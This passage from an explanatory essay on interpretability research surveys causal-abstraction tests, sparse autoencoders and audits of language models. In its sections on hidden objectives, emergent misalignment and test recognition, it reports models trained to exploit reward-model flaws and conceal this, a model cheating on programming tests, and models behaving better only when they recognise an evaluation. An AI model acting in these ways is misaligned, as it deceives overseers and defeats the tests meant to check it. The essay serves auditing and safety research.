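Successful steering is also limited evidence. It shows that pushing activations along a direction changes the behaviour, but the direction may mix several concepts, or the push may work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. For example, a direction might increase refusals by making every request seem dangerous, even though the model normally refuses for more specific reasons. Researchers can look for such problems by steering on new kinds of prompts and checking what else changes.

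### Several explanations of one small network

Even perfect results on these tests may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. They considered two algorithms, whose intermediate results appear in this table:

| Inputs | At least one is 1 | Not both are 1 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 | Correct output |
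|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | yes | no | no | 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| 1, 1 | yes | no | no | no | 0 |

Two algorithms can use different steps to determine whether exactly one of two inputs is true, and both always give the right answer. One works out "at least one" and "not both", and returns 1 if both results are true. The other works out "only the first" and "only the second", and returns 1 if either result is true.

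The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, which made an exhaustive search possible. Méloux and colleagues first looked for groups of units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They then started with the network's parts instead, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when they removed the rest of the network. On average, they could interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways, which gave more than 45,000 further explanations.

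Increasing the networks' hidden layers from two units each to five raised the median number of explanations from 8 to 3,700 when the search started with algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when it started with circuits. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network then had fewer units available for each function.

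The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they describe the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it in the network. And a circuit that computes XOR alone may not be what the intact network relies on. The networks were tiny, but in a somewhat larger one, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Nobody can search a large language model this way, so it is unclear how far the problem extends. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks it disappears in larger models needs to show why.

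Whether the difference between the two XOR algorithms matters depends on what the explanation is for. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics appear to posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Someone who only wants to predict a network's output could likewise use either algorithm. But the algorithms assign different roles to the units, so they are not interchangeable for someone who wants to know what would happen if a particular unit failed.

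Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation. They also ask whether it makes sense to reject a completely different algorithm just because it needs one more unit. They suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all the network's internal states, with causal evidence to justify leaving out any component. This standard would bring the tests closer to Woodward's condition.

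### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

A more serious problem arises when the mapping between algorithm and network can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some mapping will then make any algorithm for a task fit any network that performs it. The assumptions are:

- someone could in principle list the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text;
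- no layer loses any information about the input;
- in every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output;
- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The adding network shows why this is possible. If a layer keeps all the information about the input, a complicated enough mapping can recover a, b and c from the activations and add a and b. After a swap, it can produce activations that make the later layers return 12. A similar mapping would support the rival hypothesis that the network adds b and c first. In both cases, the mapping does the calculation that the researcher attributes to the network.

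Sutter and colleagues tested how easy it is to find such mappings. They used three kinds: one that matches variables to individual neurons, a linear one that rotates the activations, and a non-linear one that is itself a neural network. On the test with two pairs, the non-linear mapping was nearly perfectly accurate in every layer, while the linear mapping worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. A researcher using only the linear mapping might have concluded that the intermediate results were easiest to find early in the network. The most complex mappings also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

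The same problem appeared in Pythia, a family of language models built for research. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two largest of the four models learned the task. Yet with a non-linear mapping, the algorithm fitted all four perfectly before training, when their weights were still random.

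The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to perform the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex mapping, which was non-linear, was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model could do the task. The linear mapping's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Only the linear mapping's score therefore reflected what the model had learned.

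This favours simple mappings, but a mapping that is too simple will miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They also point out that their proof shows only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In one of their experiments, an algorithm that copies the first object stayed at around 50% with all three kinds of mapping. They think a larger non-linear mapping would have succeeded.

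### Limits on the mapping

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the proof but draw a different conclusion from it. If a researcher wants to explain only one precisely defined task, even a very complicated mapping identifies changes to the activations that have known effects on the output. The mapping therefore answers what-if questions, so they see little reason to reject it. They add that the changes may be too complicated for anyone to work out in practice, which would make the explanation less convincing.

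Most people want more than this, because they will use the network on inputs that nobody has tested. A child who has a general idea of "same" and "different" and passes the test with pairs of shapes and faces should also pass with arrows that point up or down. If a model can determine whether a price lies between two others, it matters whether it can still do so when the prices are in Turkish lira. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear mappings helped to predict a model's behaviour on variations like these, which a mapping that had only memorised the original examples would not do.

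For this purpose, they think it reasonable to restrict researchers to mappings that match the way the network works. Linear mappings are a natural choice for language models because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, store some sequences non-linearly, so the right restriction may vary between kinds of network.

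Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest repeating the search on a copy of the network with random weights as a check. If the algorithm fits the random copy as well as the trained network, the fit is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. Researchers can also find the mapping with one kind of input and test it on another. For the sentences about Juana and Kristi, they could test it on sentences with different names, then on sentences in which someone sends a letter instead of giving away a mango.

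### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what their experiments support. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which goes from associations to the effects of interventions and then to counterfactual claims about particular cases. They apply it to why a model refuses some requests, and one of their examples involves a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals.

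| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | Whether the model uses that information |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening there affects refusal on prompts like those tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
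| On one jailbreak that succeeded, a particular change would have made the model refuse | That change would have made the difference in that case | Whether it would do so for other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues also warn against confusing a sufficient cause with a necessary one. Copying a group of activations into a run may be enough to make the model refuse, but other parts of the network might produce the same refusal without those activations. Researchers therefore need to remove the group's contribution as well. If the model still refuses, the group was not necessary, although it may still have been active.

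Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often claims go beyond the evidence. They concluded that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the experiments had established. The figure comes from a pilot study and depends on how one interprets words such as "encodes", which could mean that a probe can read a property or that the model uses it. They attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

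A high interchange intervention accuracy means that the higher-level account correctly predicted the network's output for most of the swaps the researchers chose. Careful researchers reporting a score of 94% for the adding network would state which inputs they used for the swaps, what kind of mapping they used between S and the activations, and how well the same method did on an untrained network. They would call adding a and b, then c, "the" algorithm only if they had also tested the alternatives, such as adding b and c first.

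## When looking inside the network has changed the answer

A swap can show that an internal account correctly predicts what a network does, but a few edited prompts might have given the same answer with less work. To test whether internal access was needed, researchers can give the same question to investigators with different kinds of access to the model. A method is *black-box* if it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and *white-box* if it reads or changes the activations or weights.

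### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, could detect harmful requests. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check the method against, so they chose a practical task on which they expected it to do well. They compared it with a linear probe, which can use the whole activation. They expected a classifier limited to a few meaningful features to work better on new kinds of prompts, because it should have fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in its training examples.

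They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts given to a Gemma model and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks not in the training set. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for words in a dangerous request.

| Classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the whole activation | Nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training examples |
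| About 20 autoencoder features | Fitted the training examples but did distinctly worse on the new prompts |
| The same, after further training of the autoencoder on chats | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |

A linear probe also did worse when given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation, which suggests that the autoencoder discards relevant information. The features did help the researchers notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods detect such flaws about as well. After these and other negative results, the Google DeepMind team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not conclude that they were useless.

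This result shows that researchers may not need to break the activation down into features if they know which property they want to detect and have labelled examples of it. It is not evidence that external methods are better than internal ones, because the linear probe is also a white-box method.

### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its responses, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams with different levels of access tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded. Because there were only four teams, and they also differed in their members and methods, we can't tell from the result how much the tools for looking inside the model contributed. One of the experiment's designers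 later acknowledged that semantic search, which looks for text with a similar meaning, was a good baseline, so the experiment is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders in particular.

People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

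| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model supplies the first words of the target's responses | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

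The three most successful tools were all black-box. Without a second model to produce varied inputs, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them badly or not at all.

How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. They taught each target its behaviour using either documents describing it or sample conversations, then used a milder or a stronger method to train it not to confess. On targets trained on documents with the milder method, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. That average includes honesty steering, which lowered success by 11 points on these targets, so the other four tools must have raised it by about 11 points on average. On targets trained on conversations with the milder method, the tools made little difference. With the stronger method, they lowered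 success by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

One hidden behaviour, opposition to AI regulation, helps show why the results varied. On a target with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder found features about regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask the target for its views on AI policy. However, two of the black-box tools, which relied on better prompting, led to success in 15 of 16 runs.

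The other behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find it. When the agent had the target write users' messages, the target wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. With this method, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Three of the white-box tools read activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts mentioned Anthropic, the relevant features may never have been active, so even an internal method may depend on choosing the right input.

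The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. One target cheated on programming tasks by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Honesty steering made things worse because it led targets to admit to faults they did not have.

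A more capable auditor might make better use of the same tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with these autoencoders, which describe activations in words, outperformed baselines when investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without its training data. This was only one model, and researchers had planted its fault. The CHIVE study found no benefit from the same kind of tool for behaviours that had arisen naturally, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

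### Features behind emergent misalignment

In the case of emergent misalignment, researchers already knew about the behaviour and wanted to explain it. External evidence had suggested that fine-tuning on bad examples changes the model's persona. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found some support for this without looking inside a model. When they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad advice, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to well-known jailbreak characters.

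To look for the internal cause, they compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning:

1. They measured how active each of 2.1 million sparse-autoencoder features was on 44 test prompts, in both versions of the model.
2. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen after fine-tuning.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly caused misalignment.
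4. They looked at the texts that most activated those ten features and gave each one a name.

The feature with the strongest effect was named "toxic persona" because it responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and decreasing it made the fine-tuned models misbehave less. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison.

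The internal measurement also detected a change that the standard test missed. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic-persona feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only when bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice, or 75% for code. The feature could therefore be a useful early warning, although it may also be more active in some models that never misbehave. The increased activity could also be a sign of misbehaviour that appears only with certain cues, of the kind Dubiński and colleagues later found. Testing the 5% models with such cues would help distinguish these possibilities.

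Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They knew which behaviour to explain, could produce it easily, and had versions of the model from just before and after a short period of training. An auditor investigating a finished model may have none of these advantages.

### Tracing one answer to a feature

A feature can become more active after fine-tuning without causing the misbehaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a way to find features that are likely causes using a single model. They collect good and bad responses to the same prompt and estimate how much each feature contributed to each response.

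Let x be the strength of a feature while the model reads the prompt, and x̄ its average strength over many other prompts. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular response, so a higher loss means a less probable response. If g is the change in L for each unit increase in x, then

attribution ≈ −g × (x − x̄).

This estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature returned to its average strength. Suppose x is 5, x̄ is 1 and g is −0.2 for a harmful response. The attribution is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so returning the feature to its average would multiply the probability of that response by e⁻⁰·⁸, or about 0.45. If the attribution for a harmless response to the same prompt is 0.1, the difference of 0.7 makes the feature a good candidate for explaining why the model gave the harmful response rather than the harmless one. The estimate assumes that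 g stays roughly constant as x changes, so the researchers check the best candidates by steering.

Researchers applied the method to a model with emergent misalignment, using 35 pairs of responses, and to a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately, using 148 pairs. In both cases, it found more features that could change the behaviour than comparing activity between two models did. The same feature ranked first in both cases, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. The researchers named this feature "provocative" because it responds to emotional political argument and steering with it produces extreme and inflammatory text.

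Someone studying only the models' behaviour would have had little reason to connect a model that recommends crimes with one that agrees too readily with its users. Successful steering gives researchers a connection to test, but it does not show that the two behaviours normally have the same cause.

### Whether the features explain more than "persona"

Describing a model as having adopted a persona already explains why training on insecure code might affect its answers about history or money. With the features, researchers can also test what happens when they suppress one while leaving the training data and the prompt unchanged. The features also help address the problem that someone could attribute a slightly different persona to every model that behaves differently, because an investigator can measure the toxic-persona feature on one prompt and use it to predict misbehaviour on others. However,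 this measure is not fully independent of the behaviour, because the researchers selected the feature partly for its power to cause misalignment.

Individual features are also linked to different kinds of misbehaviour, which a single label does not distinguish. Steering with the toxic-persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice. Yet no single feature's effects matched any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour, and Wang and colleagues say that explaining how the features interact may require studying circuits.

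Knowing only that a model had a toxic persona, we would not expect it to endorse its users' beliefs too readily. If the provocative feature normally contributes to both faults, part of the cause may be better described as a tendency towards extreme language than as a persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tries to separate persona from style. The researchers identified a set of persona directions before training any misaligned model, then intervened on those directions and, for comparison, on random ones. Because they found the directions first, "persona" is less likely to be merely a label for misbehaviour that had already occurred.

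Many other features change as well. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), most of the features that changed the most had no apparent connection with alignment and concerned things like the structure of a prompt or conversation. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active in every model tested, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. The unrelated changes may have no effect on misbehaviour, but a list of changes can't establish this. Researchers would have to hold the persona features fixed, vary the rest, and see whether the misbehaviour changed.

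### Whether a model recognised a test

Two models can behave identically in every test for different reasons. Suppose neither attempts blackmail in 1,000 test runs. One would never attempt it in that situation, while the other refrains only when it recognises a test, so the two would behave differently in real use. A prompt that the second model took to be real would reveal the difference, but testers can't be sure that they have written one.

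According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, largely because the model had become much better at recognising the tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The tests alone could not have shown this, since they measured behaviour only while the model could recognise them.

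The rate in real use may not be 8%. Subtracting the direction only partly solved the problem, and it may have changed more than the recognition of tests. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Some directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail, so a model that doesn't mention tests may still recognise them. Subtracting random directions of the same size would show whether any disturbance of the activations has a similar effect.

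The effects have been smaller in later models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing test awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, but had limited effects on other evaluations. Claude Mythos Preview showed a similar pattern, according to a summary of its system card in *Evaluation Awareness*. Even with its test awareness suppressed, it behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.

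Anthropic offers two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. It would then do the same with real users, and suppressing this process would overstate its willingness to help with misuse. Researchers could compare the interpretations by checking whether the same internal representations become active when real users attempt misuse.

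Other methods read activations without changing them. During the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders to find cases where the model seemed to recognise a test but didn't say so. They confirmed their case studies with other methods, including varied prompts. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

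For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to judge whether test awareness had influenced the model's choices. An investigator examined each test transcript with tools for reading the model's internals, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how clearly the readings connected test awareness to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that these figures don't show the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. A model that recognises a test might behave better, or it might just format its answers more carefully.

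A prompt experiment on a related model gives some idea of the size of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The study was quick and tentative and covered one environment, and telling a model that it is being tested differs from the model recognising a test unprompted. Still, the experiment measured an effect on behaviour, which the internal scores had not.

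Neither approach can show that a model failed to recognise a test. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Where internal evidence helped

Internal evidence has helped most when investigators could not reliably set the suspected cause through the prompt. They can rename a function's parameters or move a television show down a list, but they can't simply write a prompt that makes a model treat a test as real. Steering lets them intervene on that variable, though imprecisely. Similarly, the persona features let researchers intervene after fine-tuning without retraining the model on different data.

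Looking inside the network has also helped when something relevant changed there but the visible behaviour stayed the same, as with the models trained on 5% bad data. In such cases the test results don't yet show the change, so a better explanation of them would not be enough.

Internal tools have helped less when the cause was visible in the prompt or when varied prompting could bring out the hidden behaviour. AuditBench also shows how much the comparison depends on the quality of the external method. The sparse autoencoder appeared to be decisive in finding opposition to AI regulation when compared with ordinary chat, but it was clearly worse than a tool that generated many varied prompts.

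None of the successful cases required a complete circuit. The researchers used a direction for test awareness or a few features linked to persona. These are higher-level variables inside the network, each summarising a very large number of possible activations. Their usefulness does not show that a more detailed account would be better.

### The pragmatic programme

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, drew a similar lesson in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. The researchers choose a long-term goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are tested, and then a task on which they can measure progress now. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, training probes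 and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only when these fail.

The team's best evidence is its own experience. It spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but it could not tell from a better reconstruction score whether the features were useful. Testing on the detection of harmful requests gave a much clearer answer. With Sonnet 4.5, the most effective way to suppress test awareness was a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team still values sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a named person or thing.

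Google DeepMind's shutdown study followed this approach. White-box methods would have taken substantial resources to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning and editing the prompt. They stopped when clearer instructions worked, which left the critic's question about Gemini's goals unanswered.

A commenter on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected that choosing research for its foreseeable impact steers people away from fundamental discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before developing them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The programme also allows a limited period of open-ended exploration, after which researchers have to test what they have learned on an objective task.

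*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a different objection, that white-box research has overhead that black-box research avoids, so if both compete on the same measure, the research that continues will be whatever beat the baseline rather than whatever produced understanding. Google DeepMind answers that a task can itself measure understanding. If researchers think they know why a model deceives people, they should be able to predict a small change to the prompt that will stop it. This answer is convincing for causes researchers can test now, but less convincing for basic research whose predictions may take years to work out.

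### The case for full reverse engineering

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging software by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger lets a programmer inspect the running program directly and discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to offer the same advantage when competing hypotheses predict similar behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will fail on future systems.

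Gao points to progress on simple tasks. In 2022, researchers explained one behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained over 1,500 channels, and the explanation still ignored other parts of the network. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team trained new models to have few connections, so the result does not show that anyone could find such simple circuits in an existing model. Gao thinks researchers could extend the technique to existing models, and that a fully understood small model would help them design larger ones that people could understand.

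He also disputes the claim that progress in the ambitious programme can't be measured. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written description, or remove everything outside a circuit, and check whether the model still performs well. He acknowledges that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, so researchers must use weaker ones for now.

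A commenter on the post doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because a model reflects much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of it in mind. It might be enough for a person to be able to answer any particular question, given plenty of time. But to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network could overturn it. If researchers settle for strong evidence instead, the commenter sees little difference between aiming for full understanding and the pragmatic approach. The commenter still wants the ambitious work to continue, because much of it seems more likely to apply to very different AI systems in future.

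Woodward's condition, applied to a circuit, requires showing that nothing else in the network matters. Gao's team tests this by fixing every component outside the circuit at its average value over a broad sample of text and checking whether the behaviour persists. If it does, that is good evidence that those components are unnecessary for the inputs tested. But the test would miss a component that affects the behaviour only when a rare cue appears, unless the inputs happened to include that cue.
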